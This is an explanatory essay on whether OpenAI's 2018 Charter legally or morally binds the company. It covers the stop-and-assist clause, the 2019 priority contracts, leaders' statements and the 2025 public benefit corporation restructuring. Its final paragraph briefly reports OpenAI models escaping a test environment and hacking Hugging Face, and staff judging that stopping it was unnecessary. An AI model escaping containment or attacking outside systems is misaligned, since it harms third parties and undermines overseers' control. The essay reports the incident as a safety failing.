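# What OpenAI's leaders have said about whether the 2018 Charter binds the company

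## What the Charter says and the ways it could bind

In April 2018 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published its Charter, a statement of principles under 500 words long. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter describes how OpenAI would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the best-known passage, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a responsible rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

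OpenAI's leaders, lawyers and critics have since given different answers about whether the Charter binds the company, partly because people use "bind" for anything from a point of honour to a duty that a court will enforce.

It also matters which OpenAI entity the Charter is supposed to bind. The nonprofit is OpenAI, Inc., a charity that the founders incorporated in Delaware in 2015 and that has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. The capped-profit company was the for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019, which capped what investors and employees could earn from it. Its successor since October 2025 is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still controls the for-profit side and appoints all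 its directors.

### The text of 2018

The Next Web reported on OpenAI's "new company charter" on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Eight days later, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that the document "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" and "commits our own organization to a set of principles" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He thought private companies should find it easier and more acceptable to commit publicly to standards that fit the technology's impact, and he gave this as a reason for having a charter. The preamble presents the Charter as the strategy OpenAI had refined over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organisation.

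The mission statement and principles that Clark enclosed match those on OpenAI's website word for word, so the arguments since 2018 have been about the same text.

The Charter has four headings, which OpenAI introduces with "we commit to the following principles". The verbs under those headings vary a good deal in strength.

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It promises to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also predicts that it will need "to marshal substantial resources".

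Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI makes two promises. The first is to do the research required to make AGI safe and push the rest of the field to adopt it. The second is the stop-and-assist clause.

The Charter's "Technical leadership" section is worded much less firmly. OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It comes closest to a commitment when it says "we'll strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission and expertise, but that is only an aim.

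The Charter's "Cooperative orientation" section contains all three kinds of statement. OpenAI says it will "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions and is committed to providing public goods. It seeks to create a global community working on AGI's challenges. It also expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

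These distinctions determine which complaints the text supports. OpenAI predicted in the Charter that it would publish less of its research, so critics who call that a breach have little basis in the text. The accusation that OpenAI is helping to concentrate power has a stronger basis because it concerns a commitment, although the word "unduly" leaves OpenAI plenty of room to answer.

### The Charter, the mission and the certificate

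People often confuse the mission, the Charter and the certificate of incorporation. The mission is a single sentence about AGI benefiting humanity. The Charter contains that sentence and the principles for acting on it. A certificate of incorporation is the legal document that creates a corporation and sets its purpose and its directors' powers.

The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. In the Charter, OpenAI says it will try to, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quotes that remark and cites the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which state the mission as the charity's legal purpose. Lawfare,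 a publication on law and security, likewise treats the mission in the articles as the legally binding part.

The mission's wording has changed more than the Charter's has. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings year by year and found that those for 2018 and 2019 still opened with an older goal, "to advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. The word "charter" can also cause confusion, because American lawyers use it for a certificate of incorporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed during its last restructuring, uses both senses. One paragraph concerns the "OpenAI Charter" and a later one concerns the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the certificate.

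### The stop-and-assist clause

In the clause, OpenAI says it is worried that the last stretch of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

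Almost every term in this passage is open to interpretation. OpenAI does not explain whether a "value-aligned" project has to share the company's values, the Charter's or humanity's more broadly. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and it is unclear whether a laboratory could qualify by publishing a safety policy or would have to meet some standard in practice. Most of OpenAI's large competitors would pass on a generous reading, but perhaps none would on a strict one. "Project" is broad enough to include a government programme as well as a company.

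The word "close" is also ambiguous. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival has passed the example trigger, which concerns only its own odds. But the promise applies when the rival comes close "before we do", and OpenAI could fairly reply that it came close first. The example doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI said only that a "typical" trigger "might be" this one. It is also unclear whose estimate of the odds would count, or how anyone would establish that a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work.

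Assisting could mean anything from sharing safety research to joining forces. OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation when it announced the capped-profit company. Any such arrangement needs the other organisation's consent, and a rival in the lead might well decline.

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the conditions hold. It provides for no board vote, outside panel or deadline, which in practice leaves the decision with OpenAI. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, noticed the same gap in the "founding agreement" that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk was trying to enforce in court. That agreement supposedly committed OpenAI to developing AGI for the public benefit "when applicable". Tallarita asked who would decide when it was applicable and answered, "The board, obviously." More than eight years after the Charter appeared,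 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations to carry it out.

The vagueness may be sensible. Nobody in 2018 could know who the rival would be or what help would be useful, and a rigid trigger might have obliged OpenAI to assist a laboratory that only appeared careful. But the discretion this leaves OpenAI also makes a breach very hard to prove.

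### "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"

This line, under the first heading, sounds the most like law. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. It comes with an identifiable relationship, such as that between a director and a corporation, a trustee and a beneficiary, or business partners. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) uses *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a well-known New York case, to illustrate how strict the duty can be. Meinhard and Salmon had joined in a venture to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty because the opportunity came out of the partnership, so he had to tell Meinhard about it and give him a chance to share in it.

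That case involved one wronged partner and one lost opportunity. A duty to eight billion people with conflicting interests involves no such specific victim or loss, and Latsonas finds it hard to see how something so broad could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". Using the word "fiduciary" in a published document does not by itself create a fiduciary relationship in law.

The line was still a fair, if grand, description of a duty that already existed under Delaware law and the nonprofit's certificate. In 2018 "our" could only mean the nonprofit, and a nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", with the state's attorney general as their representative. The line fits the later for-profit companies less well, because their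 investors have claims of their own.

### Six kinds of binding force

The weakest way the Charter could bind OpenAI is as a **public promise**. Anyone can criticize OpenAI in the press for breaking it, and customers or recruits can walk away, but a member of the public generally cannot sue over it. Tallarita observes that corporate boards often make emphatic declarations of social responsibility and that no mechanism holds them accountable for these. If the Charter is only a promise, OpenAI could revise it by editing a web page, though doing so might embarrass the company.

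Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is to turn founders' statements into legal obligations. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, a donor who wants to sue a charity needs a legally binding commitment to use the money in a specific way. Musk relied on early emails, and in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "debatable" whether these amounted to a contract or charitable trust. The court never gave a final answer. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* raises the possibility that the Charter came too late to be evidence of an agreement from the company's early days, so it might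 not have helped him.

An **internal norm** works through managers and colleagues, and there is decent evidence that the Charter once had this force. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relays the journalist Karen Hao's reporting from inside the company that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to the Charter. A group of former employees later wrote, in a brief quoted by Understanding AI, that the Charter's commitments "were considered to be binding and were taken extremely seriously". Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. She did not find the assertions false, but no court has tested them. Management can change a norm at any time, and a norm can also fade without anyone deciding to end it.

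The parties to a **contract** can go to court to enforce it. In 2019 OpenAI wrote the Charter into its agreements with investors and employees, which made it a matter of contract between them and the company, but the public was not a party. The signatories can usually agree to amend a contract, and they may have a financial interest in loosening it. Tallarita adds that no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or how to balance business against social needs in a given situation, so the board keeps the decisions that matter most.

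**Directors' duties** come from law and from the corporation's stated purpose. The nonprofit's directors must serve the mission, and typically only state attorneys general can enforce that duty. Tallarita thinks they are too busy and understaffed to do much policing. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. Shareholders can sue PBC directors on the company's behalf for neglecting the public benefit, but Not For Private Gain objects that shareholders mostly have reasons to push for their financial interests instead. Latsonas believes Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI strayed from its purpose, while Not For Private Gain regards attorneys general as regulators of nonprofits and not of PBCs. Either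 way, the duty is tied to the mission, and the Charter is evidence of how OpenAI itself said the mission should be pursued. To change the duty, OpenAI would have to change the corporation's purpose or move the work into a company with different duties.

An **undertaking to a regulator** is a promise to a public official who can act on it. The California agreement of October 2025 mentions the Charter, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and can end only with the written consent of both OpenAI and the attorney general. Nobody else is a party, so how well it binds OpenAI depends largely on how closely the attorney general is watching and on exactly what OpenAI promised.

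A **term in a certificate of incorporation** is the last and firmest of the six. Directors who act against it exceed the corporation's powers, and a court can refuse to give effect to their actions. Stockholders can invoke the term at a company, and the attorney general can invoke it at a charity. Changing it requires a formal amendment. At the PBC, amending the article that contains the mission also requires the nonprofit's written approval, and California must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives that approval.

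The PBC's certificate includes the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the certificate omits the stop-and-assist clause, and that the clause would have to be there to bind the PBC legally. However, 80,000 Hours, in *OpenAI*, the summary of a podcast episode from the same month, called the Charter, including the clause, still "binding". Both can be right if 80,000 Hours was referring to an undertaking to the attorneys general.

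## The capped-profit company of 2019 and the Charter in its contracts

In March 2019, eleven months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and wrote the Charter into the paperwork that investors and employees signed. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced the company on 11 March. They expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and they designed a new legal structure because they knew of no existing one that would let them raise the money while still serving the mission.

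### The announcement of OpenAI LP

Writing for OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever said the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements putting this obligation first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with big purple boxes that set out these terms.

This went further than the Charter's own line about a fiduciary duty to humanity, because it named the company that owed the duty, and the people whose money was at stake had accepted it in writing. It also addressed the risk, created by the new structure, that investors would expect the company to put their returns first. Brockman and Sutskever announced that "OpenAI" would from then on mean OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff, so the organisation that people associated with the Charter was now a company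 with investors.

The word "aims" still gave the company some discretion. Managers who had to advance the Charter's aims could depart from a specific promise in it and argue that doing so served those aims better.

In the post, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they were committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. They hoped that the arrangements "we describe below" would last until the mission was complete, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The post describes the obligation to the Charter, the signed agreements and the profit cap after that sentence. On the plainest reading, then, OpenAI promised to keep the mission permanently and reserved the right to change the rest, including the Charter's place in the contracts.

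In its April letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) read the passage as OpenAI's attempt to bind itself "to the mast". The letter's quotation omits the sentence about updating the implementation, which makes the 2019 safeguards look more permanent than OpenAI said they were. The coalition's main point still holds, because OpenAI did commit to keeping the mission.

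Some of those safeguards put the Charter's promise about conflicts of interest into practice. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

On the day of the announcement, someone on the forum Hacker News asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a PBC. He answered that OpenAI needed to "custom-write" its rules, and gave "Fiduciary duty to the charter" as his first example, followed by capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. In 2019, then, Brockman thought a standard PBC would not give the Charter the force he wanted.

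### The priority rule in the operating agreement

The capped-profit company later became an LLC, a type of company whose members set many of its rules by contract in an operating agreement. In a second letter, sent in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the agreement's rule that the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also warned investors that the company might never make a profit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes its statement that they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

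A ranking rule like this determines which duty takes priority when two conflict. Suppose OpenAI's researchers thought a model was unsafe, and the company held it back even though it would have earned $500 million. Investors in an ordinary company might complain that the managers had wasted their money, but OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that the managers could make that choice.

The rule therefore gives a good defence to managers who want to follow the Charter, but it does much less to restrain managers who don't. It applies only once somebody accepts that profit and the Charter conflict, and managers can often deny that there is a conflict. OpenAI predicted in the Charter that it would need substantial resources, so managers can present almost any profitable product as a way of paying for the mission.

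Brockman made a similar argument in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. He told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that licensing would fund the work on AGI. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence ran against the mission. That is consistent with the priority rule, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a licence did so.

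The quoted wording does not rank the Charter's principles against one another, so it leaves open how much safety research should give way to staying at the cutting edge. It also does not cover motives other than profit. A laboratory might cut corners because its leaders want to be first, and a rule about obligations to generate profit would not obviously apply in that case.

Most of the investors and employees who signed the agreements had a financial reason not to go to court to enforce the rule. The nonprofit, however, wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the management company that controlled the for-profit business, so the nonprofit's board could order the business to follow the Charter without suing anyone.

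Not For Private Gain argued that this control also allowed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the LLC from subverting the mission, since they supervise the nonprofit's directors and the directors had full control of the LLC. The argument is reasonable, but an attorney general relying on it would have to show that the directors had failed in their duties, which is harder than showing that the company had departed from a line in the Charter. Outsiders also had trouble judging how firm the contract was because the full operating agreement was still not public in May 2025. They could not check, for example, who had the power to amend it.

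### How the profit cap was meant to share benefits

The profit cap was the most concrete step OpenAI took toward the Charter's promise of broadly distributed benefits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The cap would give the nonprofit nothing if the share came to $1 billion or less.

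The cap would share wealth only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. This was deliberate, because OpenAI expected that if it built AGI, the company would be worth many times the cap and most of the value would go to the nonprofit. The cap would share little in the more ordinary case where OpenAI became a very successful technology company without building AGI.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a second reason for the cap in a June 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Not For Private Gain cites. He said OpenAI had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit". A cap removes the incentive to keep earning only once investors have reached it. An investor who has made five times their money, under a cap of 100 times, wants more profit as much as any other investor does.

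The size of the cap also varied, because OpenAI negotiated it with each investor and expected later rounds to have lower multiples. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was, so the public could not work out how much of OpenAI's success it stood to share. To take two hypothetical multiples, a cap of 10 times would have let Microsoft receive $10 billion on its $1 billion investment before the nonprofit got any excess from that stake, and a cap of 50 times would have let it receive $50 billion.

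Kahn reported that most of the value would go to humanity "as required by OpenAI's charter". That overstates what the Charter requires, because it contains no cap and no formula for dividing profits. Those terms were in the contracts, so OpenAI could drop the cap without changing the Charter, as it did in October 2025 when it gave all its shareholders ordinary stock.

### How Brockman and Altman described the arrangement

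In December 2018, three months before OpenAI LP was announced, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that OpenAI's leaders had discussed things they would not do for any amount of money. He said they had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". Not For Private Gain traces the remark to Swisher's podcast, *Recode Decode*.

Brockman's language became more legal once the company existed. In an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast dated 3 April 2019, he said "we have a fiduciary duty to the charter" and that OpenAI could always make the decision that was right for the Charter, even at the expense of its own stakeholders. He answered "The charter" when Fridman asked why OpenAI would not keep the power of an AGI system to itself.

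Fridman then asked how the Charter worked day to day. Brockman said that ultimate power rested with the nonprofit's board, which had a duty to the mission. Beyond that, he thought the Charter worked much as any company's values do, through employees who believed in it and would accept a worse outcome for themselves to follow it. He added that OpenAI would have to work to preserve that culture. In his account, the Charter's force depended on the board and the employees' commitment at least as much as on the contracts.

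Brockman's remark that OpenAI's "true mission" is not to build AGI comes from the same interview, where he was explaining a tension in the design of OpenAI LP. OpenAI needed a start-up's will to compete to have a chance of building AGI, but it also had to avoid ruling out good outcomes in which somebody else built it. He called this "a very delicate balance". He did not present his remark about the mission as a legal interpretation of the nonprofit's purpose, although it fits the wording of that purpose well.

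By 2023 Altman was making the case for the structure to Congress. Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, listed five provisions for a judiciary subcommittee that May:

- The nonprofit was the principal entity.
- It fully controlled the for-profit business, which was subject to profit caps.
- Each director had to further the nonprofit's mission, and its principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
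- Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity.
- "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees.

None of the five provisions mentions the Charter. Altman rested his case on the mission, the nonprofit's control and the cap. This was probably a choice of emphasis rather than a retreat from the Charter, since OpenAI's website displayed the priority rule, including its reference to the Charter, the following month. But the five provisions gave senators no assurance about any particular promise in the Charter.

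In May 2026, Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether the stake contradicted his "duty to humanity", a phrase that echoes the Charter. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), Brockman said no, because OpenAI had built "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history", and called compensation "secondary to the mission". A large stake did not by itself break the 2019 rules, which allowed employees to profit as long as the Charter came first. But the nonprofit's wealth is a poor measure of whether OpenAI kept the Charter's other promises, such as those on safety and concentrated power.

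### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Staff pushed back, and within days he was chief executive again. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, then resigned. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and had increasingly doubted that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports that former directors attributed the dismissal to concerns about honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Neither the board's stated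 reason nor the testimony in these reports invokes the Charter, so the episode tested the nonprofit's control of the company but not the force of the Charter itself. It still weakens the prospects for enforcing the Charter, because the board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the removal last, and directors who doubt what their chief executive tells them are badly placed to judge whether the company is keeping its promises.

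### What leaders told employees

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's case to consider a brief on his side. They had worked at the company between 2018 and 2024, many of them in safety and policy roles. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they said the Charter's commitment to benefiting all of humanity was central to their decisions to join. They alleged that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people, especially those worried about AI safety. Some recruits had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical.

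If this is right, the Charter, whatever its legal status, helped OpenAI hire people its rivals wanted, and those people gave up other jobs partly because of what OpenAI had promised. But the account comes from twelve former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, and they may not be typical of everyone it hired.

In his own declaration, one of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, made the more serious charge that the Charter was "a smoke screen", meant to attract and keep idealistic staff while providing "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, traces this conclusion to the lifetime non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI had made departing employees sign. Markov believed that Altman had lied about how much he knew of these agreements, and inferred that Altman was probably also lying about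 other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. The plan to restructure convinced him further.

This is an inference about Altman's character, and it is weaker than direct evidence about the Charter would be. Even if Altman did lie about the exit agreements, OpenAI's leaders could have meant the Charter sincerely in 2018 and found it inconvenient later. Employees' belief that the Charter was binding is consistent with either explanation. Markov had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that his concern was the nonprofit's control of the company and had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

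OpenAI did not directly address the allegations about Altman. In the statement Goldman quotes, the company said, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It added that it was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The comparison of corporate forms is fair, but OpenAI did not say in the statement whether it still considered itself bound by the Charter.

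Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in her ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss the case. At that stage, a court generally takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and has little use for more facts from outsiders. A jury did hear from a former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, in May 2026. According to the Mendocino Voice, she testified that the mission had drawn her to OpenAI, that the company had shifted from research towards products, and that it had disbanded two of its safety teams. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the kind of work those teams did.

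## The Charter in the move to a public benefit corporation

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, and the contracts that had ranked the Charter above profit ended. OpenAI's leaders had publicly explained the change for ten months, almost entirely in terms of the mission. The Charter kept a formal place in the new structure because the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises about it.

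### OpenAI's statements from December 2024 to October 2025

OpenAI (2024) published its original plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and run charitable programmes in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not name the Charter but repeated its definition of AGI almost word for word in a footnote.

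OpenAI moved to a public benefit corporation mainly to raise money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI. OpenAI said investors were willing to back it at that scale but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That restriction was deliberate, since the 2019 contracts put the mission and the Charter ahead of investors.

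On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Board chair Bret Taylor said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Altman told employees in an accompanying letter that serving everyone who wanted OpenAI's products currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Both men promised that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, and neither mentioned the Charter. A week later Not For Private Gain listed the fate of the stop-and-assist clause under the revised plan as "Unknown".

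The Charter appears in a letter that OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May. The letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), answered a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. It cited the Charter for the definition of AGI, for the mission, and for the line that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The lawyers used that line to support their argument about capital, pointing out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and saying that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure. They did not mention the stop-and-assist clause.

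The two lawyers also quoted the 2019 priority rule with an ellipsis in place of the Charter's principles, which left only the mission ahead of profit. Lawyers trim quotations for many reasons, and these two had just cited the Charter by name. But their quotation omitted the Charter from the strongest rule that had ever included it, while the attorney general was deciding what obligations the new company should have.

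The lawyers also misstated the mission, writing that for both entities it would remain "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The actual mission does not require OpenAI to develop AGI itself. Not For Private Gain has criticized the same error in the company's other descriptions of its mission.

Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, made the letter public in its post *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Obsolete argued that the claim about reluctant investors contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors are reluctant. OpenAI did face pressure to restructure, because SoftBank, which had recently invested $30 billion, could take back $10 billion if it did not. SoftBank's finance chief was unworried by the May reversal, saying that "nothing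 has really changed".

Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), published when the restructuring closed, again discussed the mission but not the Charter. Taylor said OpenAI had made "several changes" after its talks with the attorneys general but did not list them. OpenAI's updated page about its structure also leaves out the Charter, although the company's website displayed the old priority rule in 2023.

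OpenAI's leaders did not repudiate the Charter in these statements. They had an ordinary reason to talk about the mission, because a company forming a PBC has to state a public benefit, and OpenAI's is its mission. But they did not say that the Charter still bound the company, though they had several good opportunities to do so.

### What the two states obtained

The agreement with the California Attorney General deals with the Charter in one sentence, which says the PBC "will publish" it and describes it as containing "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The main verb requires only publication. California could argue that the description is also a promise, because the sentence appears in a list of representations on which the attorney general relied. OpenAI could answer that the description merely identifies the document.

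The Delaware Department of Justice used firmer language in its announcement. Among the commitments it had secured, it listed "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to execute the mission. OpenAI would not meet this commitment, as worded, if it left the Charter online but ignored it. But the difference in wording may exist only in the announcement, since Not For Private Gain cites both the third paragraph of the formal Delaware statement and the fourth paragraph of California's agreement for the same commitment.

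Even Delaware's version leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. A company can weigh a principle against other considerations and still decide against it, and the Charter's principles can conflict. For example, OpenAI might cite "technical leadership" as a reason to release a model that its safety researchers wanted to hold back.

An attorney in the Delaware Attorney General's office described the Charter to the Financial Times as "one of the key concessions" the state had won, in remarks quoted by Not For Private Gain. The word "concession" suggests that OpenAI would not have included the Charter unprompted. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta instead said his office had won the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and OpenAI's staying in California.

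### How much force the California agreement has

The agreement is legally binding. It names a court for disputes, and OpenAI cannot withdraw without the attorney general's consent. It sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. The nonprofit signed the agreement, but the PBC, which is supposed to publish the Charter and use its principles, is not itself a party. California would therefore probably have to proceed against the nonprofit for failing to make its subsidiary comply.

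The agreement requires the PBC to get the nonprofit's written approval before changing some parts of the new structure. For certain changes, the nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

| Proposed change | Nonprofit's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The mission in the PBC's certificate | Required | Required |
| A sale of the company or its major assets | Required | Required for a change of control |
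| Reducing the nonprofit's special share rights | Required | Required if material |
| The PBC's governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |
| Editing the Charter | Not listed | Not listed |

The omission of the Charter matters because it is unclear which version the agreement refers to. The PBC must publish the Charter "as published at" its address on OpenAI's website. If that means the text posted there in October 2025, OpenAI would breach the agreement by deleting the stop-and-assist clause. But if it means whatever is posted there at a given time, OpenAI could rewrite the page and still comply.

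Both readings are reasonable. The attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object, and he is unlikely to have bargained for a document whose commitments OpenAI could remove the next day. But the paragraph just before ties the nonprofit's mission to its certificate "as currently codified", so the drafters knew how to specify a fixed version of a text and did not do so for the Charter. The fixed reading seems better to the extent that the Charter was a concession at all, but California would have to win that argument in court.

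Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review shows how little the narrower duty requires. The coalition marked OpenAI as compliant on the Charter because the text was still on the website with the clause intact, but added that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it now regarded the clause.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the agreement. Charity law sometimes lets a private person, called a "relator", sue in an attorney general's name. But California refused Musk's request for that status in April 2025, as OpenAI's lawyers noted in their letter.

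### The safety rule and the missing clause

The strongest new rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. PBC directors normally balance the mission against other interests, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". For example, they may not consider lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a model that might help people make weapons, but they go back to balancing when deciding what to charge for it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

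The new rule is narrower than the one in the 2019 contracts, which applied to any conflict with profit and gave priority to the Charter's principles as well as the mission. The new rule covers only safety and security, and mentions only the mission. But it is better protected against change, because it is in the certificate of incorporation and two attorneys general are monitoring it.

Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has recommitted itself to the stop-and-assist clause and that the Charter will help protect the mission from commercial reinterpretation. But it objects that the clause is missing from the certificate and so does not legally bind the PBC. The objection is right about the PBC's internal law, under which directors have no separate duty to follow the clause. It goes too far if it means that the clause has no legal force anywhere, since the coalition itself says OpenAI is bound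 by its agreements with the attorneys general.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens with a series of promises by AI companies to benefit humanity. OpenAI's is the line about a fiduciary duty to humanity in the Charter, a published statement. The one from Anthropic, a rival AI company, comes from its certificates of incorporation. The two promises sound alike, but only Anthropic's comes from a document that defines the company's legal purpose.

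The safety rule could still give the clause some indirect force, because the Charter lists the clause under "Long-term safety". OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If a decision to stop competing is one, directors could not reject it because stockholders would lose money, but they could still reject it if they thought humanity would be safer with OpenAI getting to AGI first, a conclusion that would also favor the company's business.

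In July 2026, during the rule's first year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The coalition therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule, because staff can misjudge a danger without any director having weighed stockholders' interests.

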